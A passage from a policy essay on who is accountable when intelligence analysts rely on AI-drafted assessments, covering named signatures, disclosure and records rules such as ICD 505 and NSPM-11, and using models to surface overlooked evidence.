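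"Moderate confidence" needs a different check because it describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning. The brigade may arrive on 30 June even though the evidence was poor. The confidence level in the draft was justified by a claim of two independent sources, and anyone who reads the image report can see that the claim is wrong.

### From the analyst to the minister

*AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name William Martin, describes intelligence as delegation. Decision-makers can't watch an enemy's missiles themselves, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret them. An analyst who has a model do the interpreting has delegated the job again, perhaps without the decision-makers knowing.

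Suppose the commander moves two batteries from an airfield to the port because of the draft, and the brigade then attacks the airfield. The outcome alone doesn't prove that anyone was negligent. If analysts use "likely" correctly, 20% to 45% of the events they describe that way won't happen. An inquiry therefore has to look at how each person did their part.

The analyst answers for the question and the sources, including the six vehicles that may not have been launchers. The analyst can fairly say that the department had approved the tool, but that doesn't excuse leaving the image report unopened. The reviewer's responsibility depends on what they were cleared to see. A reviewer without clearance for the intercept couldn't have discovered that the sources overlapped, but could have asked where the September date came from.

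The commander answers for moving the batteries, because the word "likely" in the assessment left a substantial chance that the port was the wrong place for them. A commander who insisted on an answer within the hour also shares responsibility for the checks nobody had time to do.

The company that supplied the model didn't choose the question or ignore the 30 intercepts, but it should answer for faults it concealed and for changes it made without permission. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) orders agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. But the government's main remedies are to sue the company or end the contract, and neither helps the next analyst identify which sentence to distrust.

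An analyst who submits an assessment without reading one of its sources is at fault for that lapse. The minister or defence secretary decides how many reviewers there are, how quickly staff must adopt new models and how much testing comes first. If an audit found unread sources in a third of all assessments, the legislature should therefore ask the minister why.

Some reports may have no analyst at the start of this chain. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, spoke about the agency's first intelligence report written without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Semafor doesn't give the report's subject or say whether anyone reviewed it before release. If the report counted ships in a harbour, whoever approved the software could reasonably be held responsible, but if it interpreted a foreign leader's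 intentions, investigators would want to know who had decided that nobody needed to read the sources.

### Whether a named signature is enough

The simplest solution is to require a named person to sign every assessment and to treat the text as that person's work. Commanders have long signed papers that their staff wrote, and a captain answers for a ship that runs aground while he is asleep. The rule works for any tool, including future ones, and gives the signer a strong reason to check the text. Courts already apply it. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and it didn't matter which software they had used.

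Those lawyers could have looked up the cases in minutes, as their opponents did. A person who signs a secret assessment may have neither the time nor the access to check its claims. Suppose a reviewer signs 12 assessments a day, each with 15 factual claims, and needs ten minutes to check a claim. Checking all 180 claims would take 30 hours. In an eight-hour day with no other duties, the reviewer could check 48, about a quarter. The threat of punishment may make the reviewer choose those 48 more carefully, but the other 132 would still go unchecked.

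A signature then mainly determines who gets blamed. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in the signer's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. This may suit the others involved, because the minister who cut the review time and the company that sold the tool can both blame the signer.

Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (War on the Rocks, 26 February), describes how responsibility can disappear even when nobody tries to avoid it. Denzel is a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, where staff used Claude and other models to plan a campaign. He argues that the hardest decisions in a campaign are about priorities, such as which objective to give up when resources run short, and that no amount of data can settle them in advance. Models quickly produce balanced plans in which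 every objective has its place. Such a plan is easy to agree with because it gives nothing up, "allowing responsibility to diffuse", as Denzel puts it. If the plan fails, there may be no decision that anyone can point to, because nobody chose between the objectives.

At Denzel's headquarters, the models kept producing tidy descriptions of the command's purpose, and each one distorted a different part of its work. The planners compared the failures and advised the commander to accept three separate roles instead of forcing them into one. This is a good example of how to use a model, though it is one planner's account of his own command. It is weaker evidence that AI diffuses responsibility. Denzel bases that claim mostly on having seen staffs treat coherent recommendations as decisions, and he acknowledges that the temptation to write balanced plans is older than AI.

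His argument concerns plans. An intelligence assessment differs because there is often a fact to get right, such as whether the brigade is going to the coast. But an assessment can similarly avoid commitment, for example by calling attacks on the port, the airfield and the fuel depot all "possible". A reader can see this in the text, because ICD 203 requires a clear main message at the start.

Denzel wants staffs to show commanders where each AI-generated proposal fails. Signatures would be more useful if they were as specific. Instead of signing for the whole text, the analyst could write, "I opened the image report and the intercept. I didn't check the date of the exercise." Investigators would then know what each person had done, and the commander would know before moving any batteries that the case against the exercise rested on an unchecked date. An agency would also have to limit how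 many assessments one person may sign in a day.

McMahon's proposed addition to ICD 203 would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their own judgement and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. A supervisor could test this by picking one assessment a week and questioning the signer about it for five minutes, as the War College examiners did with their students. A signer who can't explain the reasoning, such as why September rules out the exercise, shouldn't have signed the assessment.

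Analysts must also be able to refuse to sign an assessment. ICD 203 lets them raise concerns about bias or poor tradecraft within their agency, and then confidentially with an independent ombuds at ODNI. That is a useful protection against political pressure, but it is too slow for an analyst who has to sign the same day.

### Rules on disclosure and checking

The most specific American rule is ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as ICD 505. Under it, intelligence personnel remain "responsible and accountable" for analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to challenge and reject what the AI produces. Agencies must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. They must also audit their AI systems and, as far as practicable, keep a trace from inputs to outputs. These requirements would give an inquiry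 much of the information listed in the right-hand column of the table.

The directive has large exceptions. An agency doesn't have to tell recipients about AI if operations, security or the protection of sources prevents it, and many secret reports could qualify. Except for its risk management rules, ICD 505 also doesn't apply to a free public chatbot that the agency hasn't modified, provided the analyst follows other laws and policies. Its exemption for tools that a department provides covers only non-intelligence uses, so the directive seems to apply to a military intelligence analyst who drafts an assessment on GenAI.mil. The port study is operations research, so it would normally fall outside both directives.

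It is unclear how much of ICD 505 is still in force. Its risk rules depend on a 2024 national security memorandum, which NSPM-11 rescinded together with "associated guidance", but its clauses on responsibility and disclosure don't depend on that memorandum. An archived copy of ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* from 30 July 2026 still listed ICD 505. NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days to write a new policy for AI in national security systems, which put the deadline in early September.

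NSPM-11 also makes commanders and agency heads accountable for specific obligations: avoiding censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and respecting privacy and civil liberties. An assessment that puts the wrong missile brigade on the coast violates none of these. The memorandum also requires reliable systems and calls for common testing methods, but testing a system can't show whether an analyst opened the image report.

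The agencies are already using AI while they work out the rules for it. In March 2026 ODNI was developing a policy framework and standards to speed up AI adoption, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* reports Ellis as saying that CIA analysts are experimenting with ways to validate and cite AI output. It also reports that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement.

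NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, and Britain's Ministry of Defence followed in 2022. Both sets require clear human responsibility, and NATO's also call for traceability. They cover every kind of AI, from maintenance software to weapons, so they are too general to specify how many sources a person must open before signing an assessment.

Canada introduced new disclosure rules for contractors after the Deloitte case there. The rules at least give a client a reason to check the references before paying. Disclosure is more useful when it specifies which part AI wrote, as Wilcox and Pfaff's note about their abstract did.

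An analyst can disclose only the AI use they know about. McMahon points out that AI may have processed the material long before it reached the analyst. If software counted the 20 vehicles in the satellite image, for example, an analyst who never touched a chatbot could truthfully sign a statement that they had used no AI.

None of these rules will help an inquiry if the prompts are gone. On 21 August 2026 the US National Archives told agencies that using AI doesn't automatically create a federal record (GovExec, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, 2026). Whether a prompt or an answer counts as a record depends on how people use it. FedScoop reports that agencies must keep prompts that staff circulate or use for official purposes, but needn't keep material for "personal convenience", such as unused query results. The covering memo to the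 Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* says the guidance covers only records law, not AI governance policy.

The exception for unused results is sensible for most office work, such as drafting emails, but in an assessment those results can be the most important evidence. Suppose the analyst asked the model the same question three times, got "unlikely", "roughly even chance" and "likely", and used the third answer. The file might then contain only one prompt and one confident reply. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI interactions. An intelligence agency could avoid this problem by keeping every answer the model gave to a question that led to an assessment.

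### Models that look for what analysts missed

A model could also improve human assessments. *From Laboratories to Language Models*, a Georgetown Security Studies Review article from the GPT-4 period, starts from a weakness in ICD 203. The directive tells analysts to use "all relevant information available" and to consider plausible alternatives, but these standards are so vague that violations are hard to show. In the experimental sciences, a manager can check a researcher's work against a written procedure, whereas an intelligence analyst who leaves out a document can always say it didn't seem relevant.

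Models might make such a standard enforceable. An agency could require analysts to have a particular model review each argument and to print the model's objections in an appendix. If an analyst ignored a strong objection that appeared repeatedly in the model's reviews, readers could treat that as negligence. An analyst could also make a testable claim, such as that a named model found no rebuttal in any of 72 listed articles. In 2023 the American intelligence research agency IARPA started REASON, a programme with the related aim of pointing analysts to evidence they hadn't considered.

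The missile brigade example shows why this is attractive. A busy analyst won't read 31 intercepts, but a model can go through them all and might find one that says the annual exercise has moved to June. The analyst can then judge that message in a few minutes. This is much safer than having a model certify the assessment as sound, because the analyst checks each suggestion and can discard the bad ones.

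The suggestions still take time to check. Suppose the model proposes five documents for each assessment, each takes ten minutes to read, and one in 25 reveals an important omission. The analyst would find one such omission in every five assessments, after a little over four hours of extra reading. That is well worth the time if commanders will use the assessment to decide where to move missile batteries, but perhaps not for a routine daily summary.

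False reassurance is a bigger risk than wasted time. An analyst can easily take "the model found no rebuttal" to mean that none exists, and the next reader is even more likely to. An analyst who expects the model to find omissions may also search less carefully. A model that reviews its own draft may miss the same intercept it missed when writing it.

A fair trial would need old cases whose outcomes the model can't have learned. One group of analysts would work alone, another would have the model's suggestions, and a third would have a colleague's help for the same number of hours, because almost any second look is useful. Blind graders would count the important documents and explanations that each assessment missed, and score its forecasts. In some cases, the organisers should make the model report that it had found nothing when the file did contain a crucial document. If analysts given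 that report found the document less often than those working alone, the model would be doing harm in those cases, even if its suggestions were good in the rest.

The Georgetown article also suggests using models to test the standards themselves. Researchers could give a model the same evidence with and without the instructions in ICD 203 and see which forecasts are better. The result might not apply to people, but the trial could cover thousands of questions. If the requirement to consider alternatives made no difference to the model's forecasts, the slower experiment with human analysts would be worth running.
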